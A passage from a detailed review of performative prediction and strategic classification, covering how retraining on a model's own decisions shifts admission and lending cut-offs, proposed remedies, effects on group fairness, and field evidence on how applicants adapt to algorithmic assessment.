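Sampling labels also leaves the gap caused by people gathering at a hard cut-off. If sampled labels hold the cut-off at 0.70 in the toy loop with x², everyone between 0.40 and 0.70 still moves up to it in every round, so a stays at 0.60 and q at 0.387. The decision gap therefore stays at 0.21, much smaller than the 0.66 it reached by the fourth round with hard labels. To close it, the college would have to anticipate how people respond and set a stricter cut-off. At a cut-off of about 0.90, a and q would both be about 0.40.

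Even then, the cut-off is steady only on average. The random draws still shift it slightly each year, and whenever it rises, everyone who moved fails and acceptance is 0.30 instead of 0.60. This would happen in roughly half of all years, however much data the college had. An average over a hundred runs would hide these drops.

### When the scores are wrong

A model can drift if its training distorts the scores, because each round passes the distortion on to the next. A bad fit alone does not cause drift. If a model is overconfident, for example, its scores are too close to 0 and 1. The closer they are, the more its sampled labels resemble hard labels, and the drift comes back.

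A small, steady overstatement can also build up. For a population that never changes, Taori and Hashimoto's bound allows an error of 1 percentage point to grow to 21 points with the college's label counts. The applicants who moved make this worse because they are all in one place. In the evenly spread example with a cut-off of 0.50, annotators label about 2 people between 0.49 and 0.51 in each round, and the model labels about 920. The same arithmetic gives a factor of 461 in this range, so the bound on a 1-point error exceeds 100 points and no longer limits it.

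A model flexible enough to fit that range separately could therefore be badly wrong about nearly half of the applicants, with almost no human labels to correct it. A straight line is less prone to this error, since human labels elsewhere on the scale also help determine its position.

### More human labels

If the college keeps using hard labels, adding human labels does little to stop the cut-off from falling. In the straight-line example, the cut-off falls from 0.50 to 0.41 at t = 2 when K/N = 0.05, to 0.42 when K/N = 0.3, and to 0.44 when there are as many new human labels as model labels. The simulations also drifted at every ratio up to 0.3.

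Human labels are more useful when combined with sampled labels, because they can then correct an old error. The college would have such an error if it switched to sampled labels after years of hard ones, or if it replaced generous annotators with accurate ones. Hardt calculates how fast the error fades for a language model that trains on a growing pool of real and generated text, and the calculation also applies here.

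Let e_t be the difference between the model's score and the average new human label at some feature value. Then

e_{t+1} = (1 − r/M_{t+1}) · e_t

where r is the number of new human labels and M_{t+1} is the size of the pool after the college adds the new data. Labels drawn from the model's own scores have the same average as the pool, so adding them leaves that average alone. Only the r human labels change it. As the pool grows, each new batch of them counts for less. If every round adds r human and g model labels, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to

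t^(−r/(r+g))

The exponent is the human share of the new labels, which is only 1/21 for the college. If the college discards its old data each round, the error is multiplied by g/(r + g) each time. Ignoring constants, halving an error takes the following number of rounds:

| K/N | Keeping all data | Keeping only the latest data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.1 million | 14 |
| 0.1 | 2,048 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 3 |

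The constants don't solve the college's problem. Including its 2,000 starting labels raises the first figure in that column to about 3 million and the last to 23.

A college that keeps only the latest data can even let the human share decline, as long as the decline is slow enough. Hardt proves that the error disappears if the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains forever.

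These results assume sampled labels, unlimited data and a model that can fit each feature value separately. The result for the growing pool also assumes that the people annotators label have the same features as the people the model labels, which is no longer true once applicants respond. With 2 human labels for every 920 model labels near the cut-off, halving an error there would take about 2^461 rounds.

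### The cost in noise

The drawback of discarding old data is that each model is then fitted to only 2,100 labels, most of which repeat the previous model's random errors. In the simplest case, the college estimates a single share near 50% and nobody changes their features. After 14 rounds with K/N = 0.05, the options compare as follows.

| Training data | How much of an old error is left | Typical random error |
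|---|---|---|
| All human and sampled labels | 89% | 1.3 points |
| Latest human and sampled labels | 51% | 3.1 points |
| All human labels, no model labels | 59% | 0.9 points |

Dropping the model labels looks like the best choice because it removes the old error almost as fast as discarding data does and has the least noise. Sampled labels stabilise the loop because they contain no new information about who is qualified, which is also a reason not to use them.

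There can be other reasons to train on self-labeled examples. In Taori and Hashimoto's image task, self-labeled pictures made the model more accurate, perhaps by giving it more to learn from. A college with a few thousand human labels and a handful of features has less to gain. Xie and Zhang defend keeping old data partly because a single round may bring too few applicants to train on, perhaps only tens, which is a good reason to keep the human labels.

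### Labeling people after they respond

According to Xie and Zhang's Proposition D.1, if annotators assess this year's actual applicants instead of people who have not prepared, acceptance is at least as high in every round, and it still tends to 1 when K/N is small enough. Assessing the applicants may seem better because they are the people the classifier gets wrong.

They reason that preparing makes people more qualified, so annotators assign more positive labels when they look at prepared applicants. The positive share of the training set is updated as before, except that the last term uses the qualified share of prepared applicants instead of the lower share in the original population. They add that acceptance need not rise in every round.

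The proof relies on the same doubtful step as Theorem 3.3, that more positive labels lead to a lower cut-off. The choice makes almost no difference in the straight-line example, where the cut-off at t = 2 is 0.41 either way. The annotators correct some of the labels at the cut-off, where only half of the people are qualified, but they check 100 people while the model labels 2,000. They also no longer see anyone from the strip just below the cut-off, because nobody is left there.

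### Learning who repaid

A lender eventually sees which borrowers repay, which is better evidence than an annotator's opinion. If it trains on these outcomes instead of its own decisions, it removes the false positive labels that cause the drift. In the evenly spread example, half of the people who moved up to 0.50 go on to default, and the lender records those defaults. If the cut-off has already slipped to 0.37, 63% of the people gathered there default, so the lender has good reason to raise the cut-off again.

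Outcomes also reveal gaming, which labels for unprepared people cannot do. If everyone who moved to a score of 0.50 had only gamed the classifier, they would repay at their original rates, which average 0.275. The lender would then see that their score was far too high.

A lender doesn't learn whether the people it rejects would have repaid. It therefore gets no evidence that its cut-off is too high, although it can see the defaults that result when the cut-off is too low. It can only extrapolate from the people it accepted, which works if the curve it fits happens to have the right form.

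It can also fail badly, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In their counterexample, nobody reacts to the model and everyone would repay. The model gives a score of θ to one type of person, who makes up 10% of the population, and −θ to the other 90%, where θ ranges from 0 to some maximum. The lender accepts anyone who scores zero or more.

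If the lender had everyone's outcomes, its best choice would be θ = 0, which accepts everybody. But a lender that starts with a positive θ sees outcomes only for the 10% it accepts, who all repay. Raising θ fits those outcomes better, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum, and the lender rejects the other 90% as confidently as the model allows, even though they would all have repaid. This model is unusually rigid because it cannot raise one type's score without lowering the other's. A more flexible model would avoid that mistake but would still have no data on the people rejected.

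A lender might fill in the missing labels of rejected applicants with predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same three researchers, shows that for a single group of people, the resulting error in the estimated qualification rate is the rejection rate multiplied by the average error of those predictions. Suppose the lender in the evenly spread example treats everyone it rejects as unqualified. Before anyone responds, it rejects half of the population, and a quarter of those it rejects are qualified, so it underestimates q by 12.5 percentage points.

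### Algorithms for one-sided feedback

Algorithms designed for this problem can do better than simple retraining. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies learning from one-sided feedback when applicants modify their features. It measures success by regret, which is how much worse the decision-maker does in total than it would have done with the best fixed policy and truthful applicants.

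If applicants arrive at random, the total regret of the paper's main algorithm grows roughly with the square root of the number of applicants. With a hundred times as many applicants, total regret is about ten times as large, so regret per applicant falls to about a tenth. The guarantee is much weaker if an adversary chooses the applicants, and it weakens further with each added feature. With ten features, a hundred times as many applicants could lead to 68 times as much regret.

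Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, obtain the square-root rate when labels are noisy as well, and show that their classifiers converge to the one a lender with full knowledge would choose. They assume that a straight boundary separates qualified from unqualified people, with bounded noise, meaning that the chance of an exception stays clearly below one half at every feature value. The evenly spread example breaks this condition because people just above 0.50, where the applicants also gather, are unqualified almost half of the time.

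Valdrighi and colleagues take a more cautious approach to rejected applicants. The lender works out the lowest and highest repayment rates these applicants could plausibly have, and trains against the worst case in that range. To find the range, it needs a limit on how quickly the repayment rate can change with the features. If the rate changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score, and 60% of accepted borrowers at some score repay, then between 45% and 75% of rejected applicants one unit lower would have repaid.

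The method provably keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable point that full information would lead to, but there is no proof that the model settles down. At the end of a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the ranges for rejected people were about 8 percentage points wide on average, and the model was closer to the stable point than any of the alternatives. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped a lender that trained only on accepted people, because the old data also left out rejected people.

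In the main runs, the lender had the correct limit of 0.15. Setting it 50% too high or too low barely changed the model's loss. But a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot estimate the limit from accepted people alone, so Valdrighi and colleagues also tried estimating it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. Their fairness paper likewise assumes that anyone the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. Both approaches require the lender to make some loans it expects to lose money on.

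### Regularization

Hardt shows that regularization, here a penalty on large predictions, can stabilize retraining even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to the ones with high predictions. The average outcome is

α · f* + β · h

where f* is the video's underlying quality, h is the platform's prediction, and α and β measure the influence of each. If training minimizes squared error with a penalty of strength δ on the squared size of the prediction, each round gives

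f_{t+1} = (α · f* + β · f_t) / (1 + δ)

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 1.5. Without a penalty, any error grows by half in each round. With δ = 1, the error shrinks by a quarter in each round, and the predictions settle at 0.2 · f*, so they rank the videos correctly but are too small.

An institution with a fixed number of places could use such a ranking, but one with a fixed threshold could not. If f* were an applicant's chance of being qualified, no score would exceed 0.2, so a college that required a score of at least 0.5 would reject everyone. Hardt shows that β and α · f* can be calculated from two successive updates. The college could then correct the level of its scores, but only if people's responses follow the formula exactly.

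The formula also describes a college that uses sampled labels and keeps only the latest data, if people's features do not change. For this college, α is 1/21 and β is 20/21. Since β is below 1, retraining converges without a penalty, and even a small penalty does harm. With δ = 0.01, the scores settle at 83% of their correct values, which moves the cut-off in the evenly spread example from 0.50 to about 0.61.

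The formula doesn't apply to hard labels, because they jump from 0 to 1 instead of changing in proportion to the score. Kumar and colleagues needed regularization to make a self-labeling classifier move, so there is little reason to expect regularization to hold the college's cut-off in place.

### Randomized decisions

A cut-off gives people a precise target. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) make this target less precise by drawing one of several classifiers at random for each decision. People know the odds but not which classifier will be used. The best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, since using one classifier all the time counts as a mixture. They also give conditions under which it is strictly better. On three data sets, an even mixture of two decision trees beat the best single classifier when gaming was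 neither very easy nor very hard.

Randomizing decisions could also remove the gap that sampled labels leave. Suppose the college in the evenly spread example admits each applicant with a probability equal to her score. Moving up by d now raises her chance of admission by d and costs 5d², so each applicant moves up by 0.1 and they don't crowd at one score. Both a and q are about 0.595, compared with a = 0.95 and q = 0.60 for a fixed cut-off of 0.50. Each decision is also a sampled label, so the college could train on its own decisions without drift.

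But 32% of the lottery's decisions are wrong, only slightly better than the 35% for the fixed cut-off. Raising the fixed cut-off to 0.90 would reduce this to 15%, with a gap of only 0.05 and the same q. For a college that can predict how people respond, a stricter cut-off is better, and it is easier to explain to a strong applicant than rejection by lottery.

Randomizing can also help an institution learn. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study people who arrive one at a time and can change their features but not their true labels. In their simplest algorithm, the institution starts with a list of candidate classifiers. It usually applies one at random, but occasionally it announces that it will accept the next person whatever her features. She has no reason to change them, so the institution sees her real features and later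 her true label. It then removes every candidate that would have misclassified her.

With 1,000 candidate classifiers and 10,000 people, the institution would do this for about 260 people. The algorithm learns only from these people, all of whom it accepted, so it would suit a lender that sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. It assumes that one of the candidate classifiers never makes a mistake, which is impossible if people with the same features have different labels. A second algorithm drops this assumption, and its regret still grows only with the square root of the number of people.

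In both algorithms, people see the chosen classifier before they respond. Hutton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an institution that hides its choice may never reduce its regret per person. This does not contradict Geary and Gouk, who compare hidden mixtures with single classifiers and do not study how quickly an institution can learn. Hutton and colleagues also find that when some candidate classifier is perfect and enough people have arrived, randomized algorithms must make at least as many mistakes as the known minimum for deterministic ones.

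### The remedies compared

Most of these remedies act on different steps of the loop, so an institution could combine several. A lender might train on repayment outcomes, accept a few applicants at random, and set a stricter cut-off because it expects applicants to adapt.

| Remedy | Link of the loop it breaks | What it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled labels | Decisions no longer count as certain labels | Undistorted scores | Annotator bias and the crowd at the cut-off |
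| Human labels only | The model no longer labels its own training data | Enough human labels to fit a model | Annotator bias and the crowd at the cut-off |
| More human labels alongside hard ones | None; it only dilutes the model labels | Money for annotators | Most of the drift |
| Latest data only, with sampled labels | Old errors leave the training data | New human labels in most rounds | More noise, and any bias in the new labels |
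| Repayment outcomes | Defaults replace false positive labels | Time for outcomes to arrive | No information about rejected people |
| Worst-case ranges or random acceptances | Rejected people no longer drop out of the data | A limit on how fast repayment changes, or some risky loans | Remaining uncertainty, and some losses |
| Regularization | Predictions feed back less strongly | Outcomes that change in proportion to the score | Scores at the wrong level, though in the right order |
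| Randomized decisions | People have no single point to gather at | Applicants who know the odds but not the draw | Decisions that depend partly on luck |
| Stricter cut-off | None; it offsets people's response in advance | Knowledge of how far people will move | Drift, if the college keeps using hard labels |

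## What the loop does to social groups

Most of the remedies leave annotator bias in place, and that bias may depend on the group being judged. Xie and Zhang cite an experiment in which more than 300 Turkish loan officers treated women worse than men with identical profiles. They also note that experts who have seen few applicants from a group tend to judge its members cautiously. A college that trains on such labels will accept one group less often from the start, and retraining could then narrow or widen the gap.

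The college knows which group each applicant belongs to and trains a separate classifier for each group. Xie and Zhang measure unfairness as the absolute difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, which is zero under demographic parity. The disadvantaged group is the one with the lower acceptance rate when the college sets each group's cut-off for accuracy alone.

### Two groups that differ only in their annotators

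Theorem 4.1 is about two groups with the same features and the same costs of changing them. The only difference is that annotators favor one group. What happens next depends on how the college labels its past applicants:

- With hard labels for both groups, the disadvantaged group stays behind until the college accepts everyone.
- With sampled labels for both groups, the difference persists.
- With sampled labels for the favored group and hard labels for the other, the difference shrinks to zero, then reverses and grows.

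The toy loop with a reach of 0.10 shows all three. Generous annotators give the favored group an initial cut-off of 0.30, and strict ones give the other group 0.70. Hard labels lower a cut-off by 0.05 per round, and we assume sampled labels leave it unchanged. The favored group's lead in acceptance is then as follows:

| Labels | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
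| Sampled for both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sampled for the favored group only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

In the first row, the groups reach parity only because the college has stopped selecting. Xie and Zhang call this kind of fairness trivial.

The first and third cases depend on hard labels lowering the cut-off. If the model fit its data perfectly, hard labels would not lower it, and all three cases would look like the second. The drift is also least certain for the disadvantaged group, because strict annotators give that group a high cut-off.

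### Stopping at parity

The third case suggests a way to reach parity without accepting everyone. The college could use hard labels for the disadvantaged group only, watch the difference in acceptance between the groups, and stop retraining when it is smallest. Xie and Zhang propose this early stopping. In the run they highlight, apparently on one of the two invented populations, unfairness is lowest at t = 5. Unfairness also reaches its minimum partway through retraining on the uniform, Gaussian and German Credit data. It follows a similar but jagged path on Credit Approval.

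An advantage of this measure is that the college can calculate it from its own decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their work on long-term fairness because it doesn't depend on the labels that a lender fails to see.

Even with sampled labels, the favored group's acceptance rate drops sharply in any year when its cut-off happens to rise slightly. A college looking at a single run could easily mistake such a year for progress toward parity and stop too soon.

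The more basic objection is that the proposal deliberately treats the groups differently. The college knows that hard labels inflate scores, but it would keep using them for one group because the inflation happens to offset another error. An applicant from the favored group could fairly ask why her file enters the training data under different rules.

Equal acceptance rates also don't show whether the accepted applicants are qualified. In the toy loop, the groups reach parity in round 9, when both have a cut-off of 0.30. The college then accepts 80% of each group, though only 50.5% of each is qualified. The disadvantaged group's decision gap is smallest in round 3, at 0.005, and grows to 0.295 by round 9. In Xie and Zhang's simulations, the disadvantaged group's decision gap and the unfairness are also generally smallest in different rounds.

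Since the two groups are alike, accurate annotators would have produced parity at once. Both cut-offs would be 0.50, the college would accept 60% of each group, and 29% of those accepted would be unqualified. Early stopping reaches parity by letting the college's error about one group grow until it matches its existing error about the other, and 39% of those accepted are unqualified.

An institution could aim for equal qualification rates instead, but these are harder to change. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated admission to a course that prepares students for a Brazilian school exam. An algorithm that did not account for fairness left a difference of 0.15 between the groups' pass rates. The best fairness-aware algorithm reduced the difference only to 0.12, even though one of those tested had access to every student's true label.

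### Enforcing parity every round

A more common approach is to impose parity each time the college retrains. Xie and Zhang study this for a college that uses sampled labels for both groups. The groups may now differ in their features and costs, but people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified in either group.

In each round, the college finds the most accurate cut-off for each group. It then adjusts the cut-offs to make the groups' acceptance rates match while losing as little accuracy as possible. This never lowers the advantaged group's cut-off or raises the disadvantaged group's. If both went up, for instance, the college could make both more accurate by returning the disadvantaged group's cut-off to its most accurate value and lowering the other partway back to match the acceptance rates.

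Next year's applicants prepare for the adjusted cut-offs. Members of the disadvantaged group now have less reason to reach the accurate cut-off, so they stop short of it. This can keep the group disadvantaged (Theorem 4.2).

Suppose one group is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 and the other between 0 and 0.8. An applicant's chance of being qualified equals her feature, and the most accurate cut-off is 0.50 for both groups. Parity moves the cut-offs to 0.60 and 0.40. With a reach of 0.20, and if the college keeps these cut-offs for the next round, the results are:

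| Group and rule | Cut-off | Accepted | Would pass at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, no rule | 0.50 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Disadvantaged, no rule | 0.50 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Advantaged, parity | 0.60 | 75% | 75% |
| Disadvantaged, parity | 0.40 | 75% | 37.5% |

Only the last column matters for the theorem, which defines disadvantage by the accurate cut-offs rather than those in force. The disadvantaged group does better with the rule than without it while the rule applies. But the group would lose out if the college later dropped the rule, because its members have prepared for a lower standard.

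The disadvantaged group need not become less qualified, though. In this example, a quarter of each group moves, with an average gain of 0.10, whether or not the rule applies, and the disadvantaged group's qualification rate is 0.425 either way. If the relation between feature and qualification were curved, that rate could go down or up.

### How much noise the theorem allows

When everyone stops at the same point, a tiny change in the cut-off can cause all of them to be accepted or rejected, and there may be no pair of cut-offs that gives both groups the same acceptance rate. Xie and Zhang therefore assume that people misjudge the cut-off a little, so that each person responds to the true cut-off plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

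Let θ be the disadvantaged group's most accurate cut-off and θ̃ the lower one that parity requires. Let A be the advantaged group's acceptance rate before anyone responds, and D the disadvantaged group's current rate, both at the accurate cut-offs. The group remains disadvantaged in the next round if

σ < (θ − θ̃) · √(A − D)

The condition follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which puts an upper bound of σ²/g² on the probability that a random quantity lands at least g from its mean.

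1. A person below θ reaches it only if she overestimates the cut-off by at least g = θ − θ̃. By the inequality, the probability of this is at most σ²/g².
2. The disadvantaged group's next acceptance rate at θ is therefore at most D + σ²/g².
3. The advantaged group's rate is at least A, because responding never makes anyone less likely to pass.
4. The disadvantaged group stays behind if D + σ²/g² < A, which rearranges to the condition above.

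Xie and Zhang's appendix inverts the ratio, giving g²/σ², and ends by dividing by the square root instead of multiplying. The condition in their main text is correct.

In the example, g is 0.10, A is 0.625 and D starts at 0.375, so σ has to be below 0.05. People would need to know the cut-off quite precisely, with a typical error of less than half the distance between the accurate and adjusted cut-offs. The condition also requires A to exceed D. Xie and Zhang assume this because it holds before anyone responds, but preparation could raise D above A while the group is still behind, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

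### What the theorem leaves open

According to the other half of Theorem 4.2, there are populations in which the disadvantaged group overtakes the other in a single round without a fairness rule. The proof uses a population where every rejected member of the disadvantaged group improves and nobody in the advantaged group can. That would require the disadvantaged group to find it much easier to improve, or to be bunched just under the cut-off. In the example above, the disadvantaged group remains 25 points behind without a fairness rule.

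So the theorem doesn't show that disadvantaged groups usually catch up if left alone. It also doesn't show that they overtake when people are less well informed, because the noise condition is sufficient but not necessary. Xie and Zhang's fairness simulations test Theorem 4.1, not this one.

The paper concludes that the disadvantaged group may not benefit from the parity rule in the long run because the group loses its chance to become advantaged. This is an odd standard for judging parity, which is meant to make the groups equal.

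### Why other models disagree

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* supports the worry about incentives with a different model. If a firm ignores how people will respond, fairness constraints can discourage improvement in the disadvantaged group, even when both groups now have equal opportunities and differ only because of their history. A firm that anticipates these responses can satisfy the same constraints while preserving or even strengthening the incentive to improve.

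Parity can also lead the underrepresented group to put in more effort. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) shows this in a model where the institution selects a fixed share of candidates and parity makes people compete within their own group. A college with a fixed number of places is closer to this model than to Xie and Zhang's, where anyone who meets the standard gets in.

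Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether acceptance itself changes people. In Xie and Zhang's model, people improve beforehand in order to be accepted, and acceptance doesn't change them further. *Dynamic fairness* (2019) assumes that positive decisions raise a group's future success. Even a perfectly accurate classifier can then create a cycle that leaves a group with no positive decisions, and parity breaks that cycle. But Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, found that parity can also prevent equality that would otherwise have come about, or leave the groups less qualified.

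In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) work out when a fairer policy pays for itself. In their lending example, a borrower's score rises if she repays, falls if she defaults, and stays the same if the lender rejects her. A loan to someone at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If she repays, she comes back as a better customer, and if she defaults, the lender can turn her away next time. Being slightly more lenient toward the disadvantaged group can therefore benefit both the lender and the group later.

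They prove that if the fairness rule never makes any group's cut-off stricter, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could do at least as well on both profit and fairness, and strictly better on one, by choosing some larger weight. Parity can also raise the advantaged group's cut-off, and the gain on one group then has to outweigh the loss on the other.

A loan can benefit the lender but hurt the borrower. If a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as many points as a repayment raises it, a loan will, on average, lower the score of anyone with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. A lender that measures its success by accuracy can also gain from defaults, because they lower borrowers' scores, and people with very low scores are easier to classify.

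People may also respond by not applying. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender that serves 12,000 men and 12,000 women. In the simulation, groups apply more often if they are wealthier or have had more past approvals. The study compared a rule about decisions, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, with a rule about outcomes, which requires equal average wealth. The figures are for a learning algorithm that takes people's responses into account.

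| Lender's aim | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Equal approval of creditworthy people | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Equal wealth | 47 | 4.9 |

The lender met the decision rule early on, and the rule no longer constrained it after that. Men started out wealthier and applied more, and they eventually received four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women who got a loan in each period peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. Equal approval rates did not account for the women who had stopped applying. These women stopped because of how the simulation models applications, so the result shows what such a rule can miss, but not how often people withdraw in reality.

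### Language models and users who leave

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar withdrawal among the users of a language model. A model answers users' prompts, and its answers become the training data for the next model. If a model serves one group badly, that group sends fewer prompts and so contributes less to the next round of training.

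Wang and colleagues impose this withdrawal themselves in the experiments, because companies don't share data on how their users react. In the main task, models continue news articles, and right-leaning articles represent the advantaged group. The left-leaning share of the prompts falls from 40% to 22% over three generations. (The paper is inconsistent about which side supplied more of the original articles.) Each model then continues 1,000 articles, half from each side, and a trained classifier measures the share of continuations that lean right, which should be about 0.5 for an unbiased model.

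Fine-tuning each generation of Llama 3.1, an open language model, on top of the last raised the score from 0.56 to 0.71. Training on human-written text in the same changing proportions raised it only to 0.60. When each generation restarted from the original base model, the score rose more slowly, to 0.65. Text quality also fell, from 2.54 to 2.25 on a scale of 0 to 3.

These results show that self-generated text increases the bias. They are much weaker evidence that departing users do. A comparison using the older Llama 2 separates the two, with these final scores:

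| Prompts | Left-leaning share starts at 40% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts reused | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| New prompts, constant share | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| New prompts, falling share | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Score before the loop | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that the bias grows faster with a falling share than with reused prompts. But it grows about as much with a constant share and new prompts, so the withdrawal itself has little or no consistent effect in this comparison.

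In a second task, models learn from factual and creative prompts, and the creative share falls from 20% to zero over five generations. Here too, the preference for non-creative answers grows faster than when prompts are reused. A third task uses math problems, with school exam questions as the advantaged group and olympiad questions as the other. The accuracy gap between them shrinks over the generations, but only because the models get worse at math overall. This resembles the college that ends up accepting everyone, where the groups also become more equal as the system becomes less useful.

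Keeping all the earlier data, including the original human text, slows the growth of bias. Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to generate at least four answers to each prompt, score them, and keep the best. The score combines fluency with a bonus or penalty, weighted three times as heavily, for how closely the answer matches a reference text. They also generate more answers to the disadvantaged group's prompts, so that the group makes up more of the training data. Of five methods, this remedy reduced bias the most on the news task and the second most on the creative task, where keeping old data worked best.

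On the news task, the reference is the article's real continuation, so the remedy needs human-written text for the prompts it corrects, much as the college needs human labels. A preliminary experiment avoided the rise in bias without checking for bias, by training the models to prefer the more fluent of two answers. The score went from 0.63 to 0.61 over three generations.

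## Whether real decision systems meet the conditions

The loop occurs only if people adapt to a classifier and an institution trains on the classifier's decisions about them. The adaptation is easier to study than the training, because a researcher can run an experiment on applicants without access to an institution's training data.

### Adapting to a rule nobody has explained

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total for *AI assessment changes human behavior*. They found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them.

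In a field test, researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a site for freelancers. One advert told applicants that an AI would assess them, and the other that a person would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 if they expected the AI and 4.02 if they expected the person. This is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.042), and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

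The controlled studies are more convincing. In one, 1,138 people answered questions about how they approach tasks, again on a seven-point scale. Their analytical scores averaged 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. So people adjust for human assessors too, but more than twice as much for an AI.

The difference could change who gets a job. If an employer required a score of 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. Some of their scores might have crossed that threshold anyway, since the two sets of answers were at least four days apart.

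Nobody had told these people what the AI rewards, so they acted on a guess, which Goergen and colleagues could change. In one study, participants competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight attributes. Those first asked to write down why an algorithm might focus on emotions and intuition ranked the analytical attributes lower than people facing a human assessor did.

It is harder to say how much real applicants adapt. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based hiring test. Those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was judging them reported adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

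### Adapting to a published rule

Xie and Zhang's applicants know the old cut-off exactly. A field experiment in Kenya shows how much this matters. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that lend money based on such data. Such lending apps were common in Kenya at the time, and about 27% of adults had a digital loan outstanding.

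In some weeks the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were high earners. One formula for guessing income added about 0.6 cents for each call a user made and subtracted about 0.4 cents for each text they sent. Some users saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

Across all the rules in the experiment, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction when the formula was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was visible. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but people who could not see the formula did no better than chance, and arguably worse.

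Even the people who saw the formula had a lot of help understanding it. In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that focus groups struggled with decimals and complicated arithmetic. The researchers therefore rounded the numbers and stated the rules in terms such as 3 shillings per 10 texts. A college's cut-off on a score built from dozens of features would be much harder to follow.

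Goergen and colleagues point to laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City that require organizations to be open about using AI assessment. Applicants who are told only that an organization uses AI are in roughly the same position as the Kenyans who weren't shown the formula. They may all change their behavior, even in the same direction, but they have no particular value to stop at. They would need to know much more to cluster at the cut-off, as people do in the loop.

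Secrecy does not always protect a rule. Björkegren and colleagues retell a Bloomberg story about a man who studied a phone lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Companies that coach applicants could presumably learn a rule in a similar way and sell it to people who could not have worked it out themselves.

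Publishing the formula also increased the prediction error of ordinary rules by 23%. Rules that the researchers had trained to anticipate people's responses had an error only 9.3% above that of ordinary rules whose formula was kept hidden.

### How well the best-response model fits

The Kenyan experiment supports part of Xie and Zhang's cost formula. If costs are quadratic, doubling the payment for an extra call should double the number of extra calls. Björkegren and colleagues found that behavior changed roughly in proportion to the payment, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

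But someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change their phone use found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. In Xie and Zhang's model, halving the cost of changing multiplies a person's reach by about 1.4, for instance from 0.45 to 0.63. Differences in cost therefore affect who can get to the cut-off, but those who move to it still stop there, so people with different costs can still crowd at one point.

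People may also misjudge how hard a change would be. In the experiment, changing the number of calls one makes was about 14 times as hard as changing the number of texts one sends. Answers to hypothetical survey questions implied a ratio of only 1.4. An applicant who relies on such estimates could easily try to change the wrong feature.

The experiment cannot test the most important prediction, that people stop exactly at the cut-off, because it had no cut-off. A loan is either approved or refused, but the experiment paid the same amount for each extra call, within limits on total pay. Everyone therefore had a reason to change a little, but no reason to stop at a particular number of calls.

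### Mostly gaming

Xie and Zhang assume that people become more qualified as their features improve. The Kenyan experiment could not support this assumption, because its rule was designed to predict people's incomes from their phone use, and making more calls does not make anyone richer. Similarly, telling an AI that one is analytical does not make one more qualified, at least if only the description changes.

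*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites two cases from public programs. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, so as to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for deciding eligibility for social programs, and the manipulation that followed was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget. Applicants did not have to know the formula themselves, because the officials knew it.

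These examples come from research on manipulation, so they provide little evidence of how often people really improve. Other behavior could be either manipulation or improvement. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named qualifying for bigger loans as one of their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. Someone who builds up savings may well be better able to repay, while someone who borrows from a cousin for a week to raise her balance is not. The lender may see the same balance in both cases.

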